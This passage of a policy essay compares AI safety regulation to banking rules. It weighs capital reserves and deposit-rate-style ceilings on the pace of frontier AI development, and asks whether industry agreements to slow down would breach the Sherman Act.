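A costly reserve could also reduce franchise value, as capital can in Hellmann and colleagues' model. If all developers faced the same requirement, they could pass some of the cost on to customers, as Repullo's banks do, but less of it if customers could switch to foreign or freely available models not subject to the requirement.

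The amount should depend on the risk, which a regulator would find harder to judge than the risk of a bank's loans. Banks have decades of data on defaults, but nobody has comparable data on AI disasters, and developers themselves are unsure what their newest models can do. Insurers would face the same problem, which may be why Anthropic doubts that it can buy enough cover. A flat premium would be easier to set but would recreate the moral hazard of early deposit insurance. No reserve could cover the worst cases, so this approach suits accidents that cost billions better than those that might cost trillions.

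Reserves also don't give a careful developer more time. A common limit on how fast developers train or release more powerful models could, much as the ceiling on deposit rates stopped a gambling bank from outbidding a prudent one. Developers could agree on such a limit, or a government could impose one. If two firms each stop for three months, neither gains on the other. Li Gan's model includes one such limit, on research computing.

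The design that seemed most persuasive for banks, a ceiling slightly above what prudent banks already pay, could be adapted for AI. If careful developers test a new model for three months before release, a two-month minimum would not slow them down, but it would prevent a reckless rival from gaining more than a month on them. Such a rule would do less harm than a strict limit if the regulator chose the wrong number.

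A limit on the pace of AI development would also share the weaknesses of the ceilings on bank interest rates. Development could move to countries or companies that had not accepted the limit, much as savings moved to money-market funds. Developers bound by the limit might compete harder in ways it did not cover. A regulator would also have to detect secret training, which is harder than checking the interest rate a bank advertises.

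An agreement between developers to slow down could also break competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and rivals who agree to delay their products are restricting what customers can buy. Good intentions may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous designs. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding that firms cannot justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. The argument for agreeing on a slower pace is very similar to the one the engineers made.

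The objection also has an economic basis. Incumbents that agree to slow down could use safety as a pretext to protect their profits, and customers would wait longer for better products. An agreement that covered only the most dangerous training and left each company free to set its own prices would do less of this harm than a general one. Amodei's proposal for pacing frontier AI development relies on industry coordination, so the legality of such coordination matters in practice.

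A law would avoid much of the antitrust problem. The American deposit-rate ceilings were government rules, so banks that obeyed them were not forming a cartel. Congress could similarly limit the pace of AI development or exempt specific safety agreements from competition law, with a public authority deciding how long they last. Developers can already pause on their own without breaking competition law, but any developer that does so bears the whole risk that its rivals will continue.
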